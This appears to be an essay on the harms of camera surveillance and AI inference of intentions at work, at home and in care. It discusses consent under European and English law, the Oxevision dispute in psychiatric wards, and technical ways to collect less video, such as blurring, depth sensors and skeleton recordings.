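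The evidence on output is less settled. Ravid and colleagues found a small positive correlation (0.11) between monitoring and performance on assigned tasks, but no improvement when the monitoring had no explicit purpose. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) collected data from 223 employees in China at two points in time. They linked monitoring to better performance, whether it was meant to develop employees or to prevent problems, and attributed part of the link to monitored employees' greater confidence in their own abilities. However, confident employees may view monitoring more positively to begin with. Even if monitoring raises output, it could also raise stress.

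### Human and algorithmic watchers

People may react differently to being monitored by software than by a supervisor. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested this by asking 157 students to think up ideas for a theme park over Zoom. Some students believed an AI was monitoring them, and others believed a research assistant was. After three minutes, both groups heard they weren't producing enough ideas. The "AI" was a Zoom account the researchers had set up, so any difference between the groups came from what the students believed.

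Each student then worked alone for five minutes, listing attractions. Those who thought an AI was watching listed 6.1 on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. When Schlund and Zitek asked for comments on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, as did 7% of the other group.

The research assistant had spoken to the students and then left, while the AI account stayed in the meeting and sent written messages. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in another experiment, with 117 people. The gap shrank, but the AI group still had fewer ideas (6.2 versus 7.7) and felt less autonomy. Lower autonomy seemed to explain why people criticised the AI, but not why they had fewer ideas. Neither experiment included a group that nobody watched, so they can't show how much a human watcher reduces output.

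Schlund and Zitek think people expect software to judge their behaviour out of context. People also tend to overestimate how well other humans can read their intentions. A student who stares into space may therefore assume that a teacher will know she is thinking, but worry that an algorithm will flag it as cheating. One student said of AI-monitored tests, "I try to become like a mannequin".

If this explanation is right, more accurate inference would relieve some people and worry others. An honest student would have less reason to sit still if software could tell thinking from cheating, but an employee secretly planning to leave would have more reason to be careful about what she does.

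The stated purpose of the monitoring also mattered. In the last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person would analyse some of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person (2.5 versus 2.9 out of 7). When it was to give them feedback to help them improve, that difference was no longer significant, and they were less inclined to quit whether an algorithm or a person analysed the calls.

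This is encouraging for employers who really want to help. But the participants were imagining the job and had to accept the stated purpose as true. Real workers may have learned to doubt it, especially at places like the Canadian railway that disciplined two employees using a camera meant for directing trains.

Five other experiments, reported in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), found that people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than by humans, because they worried less about negative judgement. Schlund and Zitek think the purpose of the tracking explains the difference, since Raveendhran and Fast mostly studied tracking that gave people information for their own use. For example, someone who wants to walk more may prefer to be tracked by a watch than by a colleague.

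Employers' systems usually still involve a person, though. If software flags an employee as likely to resign and her manager sees the flag, she has to worry that the software might be wrong and that her manager might judge her.

Research on people who work under algorithms is consistent with Schlund and Zitek's experiments. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks online, in three waves. It linked algorithmic surveillance to less trust, a weaker sense of fairness and more concern about privacy, and these links were stronger when workers thought the system ignored the context of their work. The survey is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments because the workers could not compare the same job with and without surveillance, but they had real money at stake.

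### A year of surveillance at home

Work has always involved some supervision, but people expect to be unobserved at home. In *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) installed cameras and microphones in ten volunteer households in Finland and logged what people did on their computers, smartphones and televisions. The 12 participants filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months.

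Computerized surveillance at home caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in all but one of the participants in a study, according to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), a summary from Aalto University. On a standard scale, the effects were less severe than depression or alcoholism. But one household left after six months because the loss of privacy and anonymity had become unbearable.

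The cameras took away the solitude people expect at home. Participants minded most about footage of nudity, sex and their physical appearance. To the researchers' surprise, computer logging disturbed people as much as the cameras did, partly because their conversations were no longer anonymous.

Almost all the participants changed their behaviour to control what the system could detect. Some hid activities from the sensors, and others moved them out of the house. Their reactions levelled off after about three months, and the Baltimore Times reports that ten of the 12 said they got used to the surveillance.

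The researchers think people adjusted to the surveillance partly because they had learned to hide things, so their adjustment doesn't show that it had become harmless. Oulasvirta said that these habits made the home "fragile", because any unexpected social event could disrupt them. For example, making private calls outside doesn't help when a friend drops in to talk about her divorce.

The study is good evidence that surveillance can harm people without any misuse. The watchers were researchers who had prepared carefully for the legal and ethical issues and had no reason to punish anyone. An employer or a worried daughter has much more power over the person on camera. The participants had volunteered through an internet advertisement, so they were probably more tolerant of surveillance than most people. But there were only 12 of them, which is too few to show how common each reaction would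 be.

### Cameras for people who need care

People who may need help have more reason to accept a camera, depending on what it films. For *Eyes on privacy* (2023), Maidhof, Offermann and Ziefle asked 146 people, most in Germany and the rest in Bulgaria, how much privacy everyday activities require. On a scale from 1 to 4, gardening scored 1.4, washing dishes 1.8, taking medicine 2.3, receiving care 2.9, showering 3.6 and sexual activity 3.9. Respondents thought brushing teeth required much less privacy than other bathroom activities, so a rule based only on rooms would miss some of the differences people care about.

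Participants then imagined living with a camera system that detected an emergency or a lapse in three situations. They rated from 1 to 6 their willingness to use it and their concern about invasion of privacy.

| What the person is doing | What the system detects | Willingness to use it | Concern about privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooking, cleaning or tidying | A fire | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Spending time with friends or grandchildren | Forgotten medicine | 3.8 | 4.5 |
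| Showering, using the toilet or changing clothes | A fall | 3.6 | 4.7 |

Willingness was slightly above the middle of the scale even for the bathroom, where a fall might go unnoticed. Maidhof and colleagues think the emergencies made participants more accepting than those in some earlier studies. They also warn against assuming that everyone would give up privacy to save their life, because some people may not want a camera to call for help without asking them. Participants were 37 on average and only nine needed care, so most were guessing about a distant future.

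Older people's own views are more varied. *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults’ Acceptance* (Tham, Brady and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 studies of people aged 60 or over and camera-based technology in private homes. Privacy and data security were the main barriers to acceptance. In several studies, older people agreed to have motion sensors or microphones but unanimously refused cameras. In one study, people who did have cameras blocked the lenses, hid behind furniture and walked backwards to stop the system detecting their faces.

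Some people objected to what the camera would report. One woman complained that if she lay down for her "little granny nap", somebody would learn that she was resting. In two studies, people feared that relatives would use such information to move them into care early. Such worries may be one reason residents often like cameras less than families and staff do.

Others welcomed the cameras. One person who was afraid of falling at night said, "I really do feel safer". Some thought they would have more privacy at home with a camera than in a care home, where other residents come and go. People who had already had a fall, a stroke or a heart attack were generally more accepting. In one study, participants who had preferred sensors without cameras changed their minds when they imagined having an accident at home.

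People also wanted a camera more for later life than for now. In another study, 95.5% agreed that the technology would be useful in later life, but only 25.3% thought it would be useful to them now, and 15.5% were willing to use it now. If a family asks a healthy 70-year-old whether she would mind a camera one day, her answer may therefore be different on the day they install it.

People found cameras easier to accept when they had control over them. They wanted to decide when a camera recorded and who received the information, and many also wanted it to blur their image. Some felt less spied on if the camera switched on only when it detected movement, or at times they had chosen. Some trusted their relatives with the information, while others wanted only health professionals to have it. Letting the family see everything by default would suit the first group, but the second might cover the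 lens.

As in Finland, some people got used to the cameras. One said the technology had "become part of the scenery". But in one long-term study, everyone who stopped using the technology did so because it made them uneasy or panicked. Long-term studies may therefore make adjustment look easier than it is, because people who can't adjust tend to drop out.

The review left out care homes, whose residents may have the least say over whether there is a camera in their room.

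### Does inference add to the harm?

None of these studies isolates the effect of knowing that an AI is inferring your intentions. Schlund and Zitek changed who was watching, but not what the watcher was trying to find out. Oulasvirta and colleagues studied several sensors together. Maidhof and colleagues described systems that interpret footage, but didn't compare them with cameras that only record.

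The closest comparison is in the working paper by Ravid and colleagues, who class monitoring of thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive kind. They rank it above monitoring of a person's body or location, which includes video. Software that infers intentions would arguably move an ordinary camera into the most invasive category. Stress did not differ significantly between the categories. This is weak evidence that inferring intentions adds no stress, because the most invasive category covers practices such as reading personal emails and collecting biometric data, which are quite different from inferring intentions from video.

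A direct test of whether inferring intentions adds to the harm of being recorded would put two groups in the same room with the same camera and watcher. One group would be told that the camera only records, and the other that an AI also infers what they intend to do. A third group with no camera would show how much harm the recording does by itself. Participants would also need a task whose results matter to them, since a five-minute task with pegs would probably show no effect.

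Inferring people's intentions may do some extra harm. The Finnish participants coped by controlling what the sensors detected, which is much harder for people who don't know what their behaviour reveals. The man in the kitchen could take his pill in the bedroom, but the glass of cold water might still reveal what he was doing. Maidhof and colleagues found that eating and drinking need very little privacy, while taking medicine needs more. Someone who agrees to a kitchen camera because they only eat and drink there may not realise that it can also reveal that they take medicine.

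Many people may already assume the worst about cameras, so learning that software infers their intentions might change little for them. Others may never think about it, and inferences they don't know about can't make them anxious. An employer who explains exactly what the software infers could therefore cause more stress than one who says nothing. That is a poor argument for secrecy, because the employer could still use the inferences against workers.

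## Whether the people watched can consent

An employer or care home that explains what its software infers may make people more anxious, but without an explanation they can't consent to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets four main conditions for valid consent, and British law has kept them:

- Free: the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it.
- Specific: they agree to a stated purpose, and not to anything the organisation might think of later.
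- Informed: they know who wants the data and what for.
- Revocable: they can withdraw at any time, as easily as they agreed.

They also have to do something to show that they agree, such as signing a form. Silence doesn't count.

The man with a robot arm on his wheelchair easily meets these conditions, because he chose the arm, knows what it does and can switch it off. Few people on camera at work, at home or in care are in his position. Consent is much of the difference between the robot arm and a hidden camera, though it doesn't determine whether a camera is legal, since organisations can often rely on other legal grounds.

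### When the employer asks

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, doubts that employees can freely consent to monitoring. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, it said that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences, and gave workplace cameras as an example. It therefore said employers shouldn't rely on consent for most of what they do with employees' data.

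The Board allowed for exceptions, such as when a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office. Employees who don't want to appear can sit at equivalent desks elsewhere until the crew leaves, without penalty. Consent works here because the filming is short and the employer has little reason to care who agrees. An employer who films the whole office every day can't offer employees an unfilmed desk.

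Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, a remote worker in New Jersey who alleges that she lost her job for refusing to be photographed. She had worked from home since 2018 and had good reviews. In August 2026, she says, her employer, Sutherland Healthcare Solutions, told her that software called Sentinel AI would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, or some 160 times a day. She objected that the stress could make her lupus flare up, and her doctor asked the company to monitor her less often. According to the lawsuit, the company told her to accept the monitoring, travel to the office every day (a six-hour round trip) or lose her job. It dismissed her on 8 September.

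These are one side's allegations, and they don't include a claim that the software inferred her intentions. If they are true, she knew what the system would do, so her consent could have been informed, but it could not have been freely given because every alternative meant losing her job or six hours a day.

Her lawyers accuse the company of failing to make a reasonable accommodation for her health. A colleague without a medical condition might not have that argument. A British case also depended on disability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Remote worker with anxiety wins discrimination case* that a tribunal found Holiday Extras had discriminated against a remote employee with anxiety, ADHD and autism by refusing to let her work with her camera off.

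A Dutch court went further in 2022. The American software company Chetu had told an employee in the Netherlands to share his screen and keep his webcam on all working day during a training programme, and sacked him when he refused. *Staffer fired for refusing to keep his webcam on wins $73,000 payout* (Alice Hearing, 2022) reports that the court found the webcam requirement violated his human rights. That reasoning seems to protect healthy employees as well.

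Even freely given consent might not be specific. An employee who lets her employer take webcam photographs to check that she is at her desk has not agreed to let software use them to estimate whether she is about to resign. Withdrawing consent may also be harder than refusing at the start, because a manager is likely to wonder why the employee changed her mind.

### People who didn't buy the camera

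Someone who sets up a home camera accepts the company's terms, but the camera also films everyone else who comes through the door.

A woman who agreed to her partner's camera because it would deter burglars has not agreed to let him search last week's footage for signs that she is planning to leave him. In more than 30 interviews with The New York Times in 2018, victims of domestic abuse, lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders described how abusers used internet-connected devices to watch, listen to and frighten people at home. The interviews can't show how common such abuse is, and they predate video-language models, which would let an abuser search footage without watching it. If the woman asks her partner to remove the camera, the request itself may make him suspicious.

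Parents normally consent on behalf of young children, but with a home camera the parents are also the people watching. This matters more as children grow up. A 15-year-old may have good reason to hide some plans from her parents, such as a plan to tell a teacher about trouble at home.

Guests who know about a home camera can refuse to be recorded by leaving, but passers-by usually don't get the chance to refuse, because the homeowner would have to stop each of them on the pavement and ask. In a proposed class action from June 2026, Virginia residents allege that Google's Nest cameras and doorbells scan passers-by's faces and store "faceprints" without their consent, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. A second lawsuit, in July, alleges that the collection "goes beyond scanning faces", according to Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting'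 Passersby Data*.

Nannies, cleaners and home care workers face the same pressure as office employees, usually without colleagues to support them. In a 2022 study, Julia Bernd and colleagues interviewed 25 nannies in the United States about smart home cameras. The nannies' attitudes often depended on how their employers used the footage, and differences in power affected whether they could set conditions on its use. For example, a nanny might not mind if a mother looks in on her sleeping baby, but might object to a message asking why she has sat down. AI summaries make such messages more likely, because the mother no longer has to watch the video to know what the nanny is doing. A live-in nanny is in a worse position, since she may have nowhere off camera to go after work.

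### Deciding for someone with dementia

England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 treats capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The person has to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. The law presumes adults can do this until someone establishes that they can't.

A woman with dementia may be able to decide whether she wants a camera in her hallway, but not whether she wants software to look for changes in her habits over the next year. Fewer residents will have the capacity to decide about inferences that are harder to explain, so other people will make those decisions for them more often.

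That person may be a relative she gave lasting power of attorney while she was well, or a court-appointed deputy. If nobody has that authority, staff and family have to work out what is in her best interests. The relative who decides may also be the one who wants to watch. Relatives tend to like cameras more than residents do, as the survey by the care home company HC-One found.

Researchers often leave out people with dementia too. *Inclusion of Older Adults in the Research and Design of Digital Technology* (Mannheim, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) cites a review which found that studies of technology for people with dementia mainly asked for family caregivers' views. When researchers did seek the views of people with dementia, they often got them through someone else. Mannheim and colleagues argue that people with cognitive decline can give valuable information themselves, and that older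 adults often see technology differently from others involved in their care.

Advance consent could give more say to a person who is likely to lose the capacity to decide. While she still can, she could write down which rooms she would allow a camera in, what it may look for and who may see the results, so that her family doesn't have to guess. But a camera she accepts today as a fall detector may, after a software update, be used to answer any question about her day. She may also feel differently in five years, when she no longer remembers agreeing. Advance consent would be safer if it covered only the purposes she named and lapsed when the system changed.

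Monitoring a resident who can't legally consent should also depend on her continuing assent, meaning her willingness to go along with it. If she covers the lens (as someone at a Swedish nursing home did with a cap), avoids the room or becomes upset near the camera, staff should treat that as a possible refusal. She might be covering the camera only because its light keeps her awake, but staff can turn the camera off for a few days and see whether she is calmer. They should be more cautious about treating calm as agreement, because she may not know that the white box near the ceiling is a camera.

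### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Up to half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, use a system called Oxevision. An infrared camera in the patient's bedroom measures pulse and breathing, and the system alerts staff to unusual activity. The dispute over Oxevision is a clear recent example of how consent can fail in care, although the system doesn't describe anyone's intentions in words.

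*NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring*, a BBC News report by Woodward, describes the case of Miss B, whom the Essex mental health trust admitted in October 2021. She said that staff never asked for her consent, contradicted one another about whether the camera was recording, and refused to turn it off. When she showered, they told her how many minutes she had been in there and asked her to hurry up because of the alerts. She described a "feeling of constantly being watched", even though nobody was in the room with her.

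The health ombudsman partly upheld her complaint in spring 2026 and told the trust to pay her £925. According to Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, the ombudsman found that the trust had failed to seek her consent, give her adequate information, turn the camera off when she asked or keep sufficient records. The trust apologised.

She was probably not the only patient in this position. The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of mental health patients in Essex, heard evidence about Oxevision in October 2025. NSUN, a campaigning mental health network, reports that the trust's representative admitted staff had assumed patients' "implicit consent" when they came into hospital. By the ordinary test, that isn't consent, because the patients had done nothing to show they agreed. NSUN also says that many patients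 never learn that the cameras record 24 hours a day. In Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, a patient called Ellie says she protested against the camera and was told she had "no choice".

For some patients, a camera may worsen the illness. Sophie Alderman, who was afraid of being spied on, died in 2022 while under the trust's care. Her mother says in Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* that there was no clear record that Sophie understood the camera or consented to it. In the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025), the trust's witness agreed that it should have anticipated this kind of distress sooner. The witness also said the trust had no way to remove or block a camera, so a patient who refused monitoring would still have had to sleep under one.

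NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, issued guidance in February 2025. Under NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, staff should:

- ask every patient who has capacity for consent, and never apply a technology to a whole ward as a matter of course
- explain, in a form the patient can follow, what the technology is for and how the hospital will collect, store and use the data
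- if a patient lacks capacity, ask someone with legal authority to decide, or follow a best-interests process if there is no such person
- assess capacity again when the patient's condition changes, and ask for consent if they regain it
- give the patient a written plan that says when staff will review the technology and how to withdraw consent

This covers all four conditions, but NSUN complains that trusts are urged, not obliged, to follow the principles. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates and inspects hospitals, also seems to expect less for detained patients. According to its *Brief guide*, inspectors check whether staff have considered these patients' views, but look for consent or a best-interests assessment in other cases. Detained patients, who can't leave, therefore appear to have the weakest protection.

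LIO Health, which makes Oxevision, told Williamson that the system had flagged 935 incidents involving ligatures and 436 of self-harm on the Essex trust's wards. That count doesn't show how many of these incidents staff would otherwise have missed, and NHS England cites a review which found that the evidence doesn't support using surveillance technology to improve safety in these wards. Even if a camera can save a suicidal patient's life, letting her refuse it isn't necessarily reckless, because she can still have checks in person.

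Rachel Harger, a solicitor for the campaign group Stop Oxevision, argues that consent "is not a cure-all". She told Williamson that asking patients to agree becomes a formality if the hospital has no good clinical reason to film them in their bedrooms. She is right that consent can't replace a clinical reason. A patient who hopes to go home soon may also sign to seem cooperative.

Rethink Mental Illness said in a 2025 update to *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) that trusts should pause the system until they can show that they follow the principles. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that lawyers for bereaved families asked the inquiry in October 2026 to recommend suspending it across England. The trust in Essex now leaves the system off unless a patient gives informed consent, according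 to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), which cites board minutes.

### Agreeing to inferences nobody can foresee

Miss B knew what a camera was, but people who agree to intention inference also need some idea of what a model might conclude from the footage, which is much harder to get.

In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, most of them students, about what AI models could infer from videos posted on social media. Fourteen said that models could work out where someone was and what was going on, and 13 mentioned age or gender. Only seven mentioned income, and five mentioned occupation. Eleven doubted the accuracy of inferences about things like income, education and lifestyle.

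They mostly expected a model to rely on clues they could see themselves. One thought it would need a student card to infer someone's education, and another thought a payslip would reveal their income. But five people described fear, shock or a sense of violation at what a model had revealed. One said "I was dumbfounded" after a model identified the street where a photo of a pigeon was taken.

People who expect a model to look for payslips will hide them, but this does little good if the model relies on other cues. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, for example, a model took slow camera movement as a sign that a woman was filming. Most of the study's 17 participants already used AI models, so other people may be even less able to predict what a model will infer. The participants also spoke mainly about facts such as age and location, and inferences about intentions are probably harder to predict.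 People can choose which videos to post, but an employee on camera all day can't withhold the hour in which she looked unhappy.

Even an honest operator can't fully inform people about future inferences. A care home can explain what its software does now, but it doesn't know what next year's model will be able to infer from the same recordings. People who consent to "AI analysis" of stored footage are therefore agreeing to almost any inference that later software can make.

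A care home resident could consent to specific inferences only. She might allow the system to infer when she is getting up and tell the night nurse, but not to infer anything else. Neither she nor the nurse would need to foresee every possible inference, because the agreement would rule out all the others. She would still have to trust the care home to keep to it.

The home could also run its system for a week, show the resident what it had inferred, and then ask whether she wanted to continue. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who saw what companies had inferred about them tended to reject other companies' apps using sensitive inferences, such as their location. The system would have to make inferences about the resident before she could reject them, so she would need to agree to the trial first, and the home would need to delete the results if she then chose not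 to continue.

### Making consent mean more

Organisations could ask for consent again at regular intervals. This suits patients whose capacity to consent comes and goes, and households whose camera gains new features. But people who face the same question every month soon stop reading it, and repeated requests may upset someone with dementia. Asking again when something changes, such as the software, the person's health or who receives the results, would be better. Neither approach helps an employee who was afraid to refuse the first time.

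A physical off switch or a shutter over the lens would help more people. A guest or a cleaner could use it without an account, and everyone in the room could see that the camera was off. In October 2025 the Essex trust's witness told the Lampard Inquiry that the trust had asked Oxevision's maker about adding a shutter, and that the maker was redesigning the equipment but had given no firm date. However, a shutter doesn't delete earlier footage, and it protects a nanny only if her employer lets her close it.

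Employees can consent freely only if refusing does them no harm. An employer could, for instance, judge remote workers by the work they finish and promise not to penalise anyone who declines to go on camera. Inferring intentions creates a further problem, because a refusal can itself suggest what someone intends. If a company introduces software to predict resignations, the employees who plan to leave have the most reason to refuse it. How much a refusal reveals depends on whether the software is on or off by default.

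| Default | Employees planning to leave who stay out | Other employees who stay out | Chance that someone who stays out is planning to leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On, and employees may opt out | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 36% |
| Off, and employees may opt in | 95 of 100 | 720 of 900 | 12% |

These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two rows is realistic, because most people don't change a default setting. In the first row, opting out raises the manager's estimate from 10% to 36%, even though the software hasn't analysed anything. In the second row, someone who deliberately stays out looks the same as someone who just left the default alone, so the manager learns very little. It would be safer still if managers couldn't see who had opted in.

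In care, refusing the camera often has some unavoidable drawback. A patient who declines it may wake up when a nurse opens the door to check on her. Staff can't remove that drawback, but they don't have to add to it by treating the patient as difficult, as Ellie says staff did with her.

Workers can also decide together. German law requires an employer to get the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. It is harder for an employer to punish a whole workforce for refusing than to punish one person. A council can also bring in experts and bargain over details that no single employee could, such as which inferences the software may make, who sees them and whether managers may use them in disciplinary cases.

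A collective agreement isn't the same as consent from each person, because a majority can accept something that seriously harms a few. Von Sander-Timinski has lupus, but most colleagues don't and might have tolerated the photographs. Individuals therefore still need a right to object. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that agreements with works councils must meet the main requirements of data protection law. Agreements also need enforcement. A Canadian railway company disciplined two employees using a camera that their union had accepted only for directing trains.

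Many workers have no union or works council to bargain for them, and a nanny may be the only employee in the house. Unions can press for laws that would also cover these workers. Gelman (2026), in *Not Fired by a Robot*, reports that New Jersey's main union federation, which represents about a million members, launched a campaign in September 2026 for a state bill on AI at work. The bill was still in committee.

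Patients also have a say, but a weaker one. NHS England says that trusts must involve people who have been inpatients when buying, testing, introducing and evaluating a technology, and that these people should include some with differing views. Before the Essex trust put a glowing camera in Miss B's room, former patients might have warned it that such a camera would frighten some people. But unlike a German works council, they cannot stop the purchase.

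## Whether collecting less video protects people

People who can't realistically refuse a camera may still be better off if it records less. Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and sharing no more personal data than a stated purpose needs, and European law requires it. A care home that wants to know when a resident gets up at night doesn't need a picture of her face. Engineers can remove information at several points between capture and storage, and how much this protects people depends on which point they choose.

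### Fewer cameras and simpler sensors

A camera that covers only the hallway can't record what happens in the bathroom, and no later software can recover it. But the system will also miss a fall in the bathroom. Recording only at certain hours, or only when something moves, has similar effects, though a record with gaps can still reveal a habit.

Another option is to store occasional still pictures instead of video. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B could infer people's occupations from whole videos and from single frames. The model declined to answer more often with single frames, but its reported accuracy fell only from 46% to 38%. If those accuracy figures count only the answers the model gave, 1,000 attempts would produce about 141 correct occupations from whole videos and 56 from single frames. Stills would therefore protect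 many people, but probably not someone whose picture shows a uniform.

A depth camera measures how far away things are instead of recording their colour. It hides skin tone, clothing patterns and the label on a pill bottle, but it still captures a person's shape, posture and movement. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (Ul Amin, Ayaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 studies of software that recognises actions while hiding private details. In one, software using depth images kept 90–95% of the accuracy it had with colour images. Many depth cameras also contain an ordinary colour camera, so the people they film have to trust the operator not to use it.

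Thermal sensors can record even less. *TaFall* (2026) describes a fall detector built around a $10 sensor that measures heat at 80 by 62 points, about 1/400 as many as in a high-definition video frame. The sensor works in the dark and shows roughly how someone is posed without showing their face. But people can still ask new questions about a low-resolution recording. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) describes using a general AI model, without special training for the task, to check such thermal video for falls, and the same model could presumably answer other questions about it too.

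Lowering the resolution of ordinary video makes actions harder to recognise. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2025) tested this in *Privacy Beyond Pixels* on a standard collection of short clips. Software recognised 90.3% of the actions at full resolution, 81.8% at half and 66.2% at a quarter. Lower resolution also made it harder for software to detect private attributes such as gender and skin colour in pictures, with the detection score falling from 63.6 to 55.6 and then 52.8.

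### Blurring the picture

Software can also blur a video after the camera has recorded it. One study in the review by Ul Amin and colleagues found that moderate blurring preserved 85–90% accuracy in recognizing actions while making faces harder to identify. But blurring can greatly reduce accuracy and still hide very little.

Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy*, compared blurring with their own filter. The filter divides a video into small patches and scores each by how much it helps to recognise the action, minus half of how much it helps to detect private attributes. It drops the lowest-scoring patches in three stages. The private attributes were whether the clip showed a face, skin colour, gender, nudity or a familiar relationship. The table gives results for one collection of 6,849 clips, and its scores for random guessing come from Fioresi and colleagues.

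| Version of the video | Actions recognised | Score for detecting private attributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 81.1% | 76.6 |
| Strong blur | 40.9% | 74.3 |
| A quarter of the resolution | 31.3% | 69.8 |
| Filter dropping 10% of patches per stage | 79.6% | 70.3 |
| Filter dropping 30% of patches per stage | 60.1% | 55.8 |
| Random guessing | 2.0% | 58.3 |

In tests by Aslam and colleagues, strong blurring halved software's accuracy at recognising actions but hid almost nothing about five private attributes. They had trained new software on the blurred videos, so it could learn how each attribute looks through a blur, and an attacker could do the same. With their own filter at its stronger setting, software could detect the attributes no better than by guessing, but could still recognise three actions in five. However, they trained the filter to hide those five attributes, so it might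 not hide signs of illness. The loss of accuracy from blurring also varies between tests. Fioresi and colleagues found a drop of only about six percentage points on their clips.

An attacker may also be able to undo a filter. Ul Amin and colleagues point out that attacks using neural networks often reverse a blur, although researchers tend to assume nobody can. Fewer than 10% of the studies they reviewed tested an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

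Fioresi and colleagues did test this on a filter that changes the numerical code a model extracts from a video, instead of the picture. On the same collection, their filter lowered the score for private attributes from 76.4 to 70.5. An attacker who had seen only examples of the code before and after filtering could not recover the attributes. An attacker with a full copy of the filter raised the score to 73.7, undoing more than half of the protection. The researchers consider that attack unrealistic in most deployments, but it seems more plausible for a home camera, since anyone can buy one and take it apart.

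Some filters are reversible by design. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes a way to replace faces so that someone with a secret key can restore them exactly. A shop could use it to identify a thief without showing every customer's face to whoever reviews the footage. But if an employer holds the key, the filter doesn't protect employees from the employer.

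Most of these methods are supported only by test results. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise while a model learns, so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular person's video was in the training data. In a study that Ul Amin and colleagues discuss, accuracy fell from 98% without the guarantee to 76% with a weak one and about 45% with a stronger one. The guarantee covers only the people whose videos trained the model, so it doesn't protect a resident whom the finished system monitors.

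### Silhouettes and stick figures

A system can keep only a person's outline, or a "skeleton" that lists the positions of their joints over time. A skeleton leaves out the face, clothes and room, but it also leaves out objects, which matter a great deal for inferring intentions. A man in a kitchen appears as a stick figure raising its hand to its mouth, whether he is taking a pill or eating a biscuit.

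Recordings that capture only movement can still be revealing. *Decoding Psychological States Through Movement* (2026) compares colour, infrared, depth and skeleton recordings, and concludes that recordings containing more information usually protect privacy less. It recommends skeleton recordings as the more private choice, but its aim is to infer people's psychological states from how they move.

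People can also be recognised by how they move. *GaitProtector* (2026) warns that silhouettes still reveal a person's gait, or way of walking. *StablePrivacy* (2026) describes a system that redraws each person in a video but keeps their poses. Gait recognition software correctly identified people 24.7% of the time from the original videos and 13.0% from the redrawn ones.

In *MIRAGE*, Carr, Che and colleagues (2026) tried to disguise the people in skeleton recordings with software that slightly shifts the joints in each frame, based on the person's earlier movements. They then trained other software to identify which of 40 people each recording showed. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

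| Version of the skeleton | Person identified | Action recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Joints shifted using one frame at a time | 69.4% | 88.7% |
| Joints shifted using earlier frames too (MIRAGE) | 43.4% | 83.9% |
| Movement transferred to another person's body | 12.2% | 55.4% |

A stronger attacker identified the person in 49.3% of the MIRAGE recordings, and some people were easier to identify than others. Carr and colleagues conclude that their method "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize". The accuracy figures also apply only if whoever uses the skeletons retrains their software on the altered version. Without retraining, action recognition accuracy on MIRAGE recordings fell to 37%.

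Being in a very large group may not protect people either. Carr and colleagues cite a study that identified 55,541 virtual reality users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movements.

These attacks require recordings of people whose names the attacker already knows. An outsider who steals a file of skeletons may not have such recordings, but an employer with cameras at the entrance does. A care home can tell who is in a resident's bedroom without gait recognition. Disguised skeletons therefore protect people mainly from outsiders and do little against the organisation that installed the camera.

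### Keeping only the answer

*StickFigure* (2026) describes a camera for bedrooms and assisted living that extracts a stick figure of the person on its own chip and discards each colour frame before any image leaves the device. Someone who broke into the care home's server would find stick figures but no photographs. The resident still has to trust the camera's built-in software, which the manufacturer might be able to change with an update.

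Small chips can't run large models. The one in StickFigure has a megabyte of working memory, far too little for a video-language model. Ul Amin and colleagues found that researchers had hardly tested real-time recognition on such devices, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost. But the limit could help protect residents, because a device that can recognise only a few events can't be used to find out other things about their lives. StickFigure weakens this protection by sending out the skeleton, which other software can analyse for any activity and which therefore reveals more than a camera that sent only the words "getting up".

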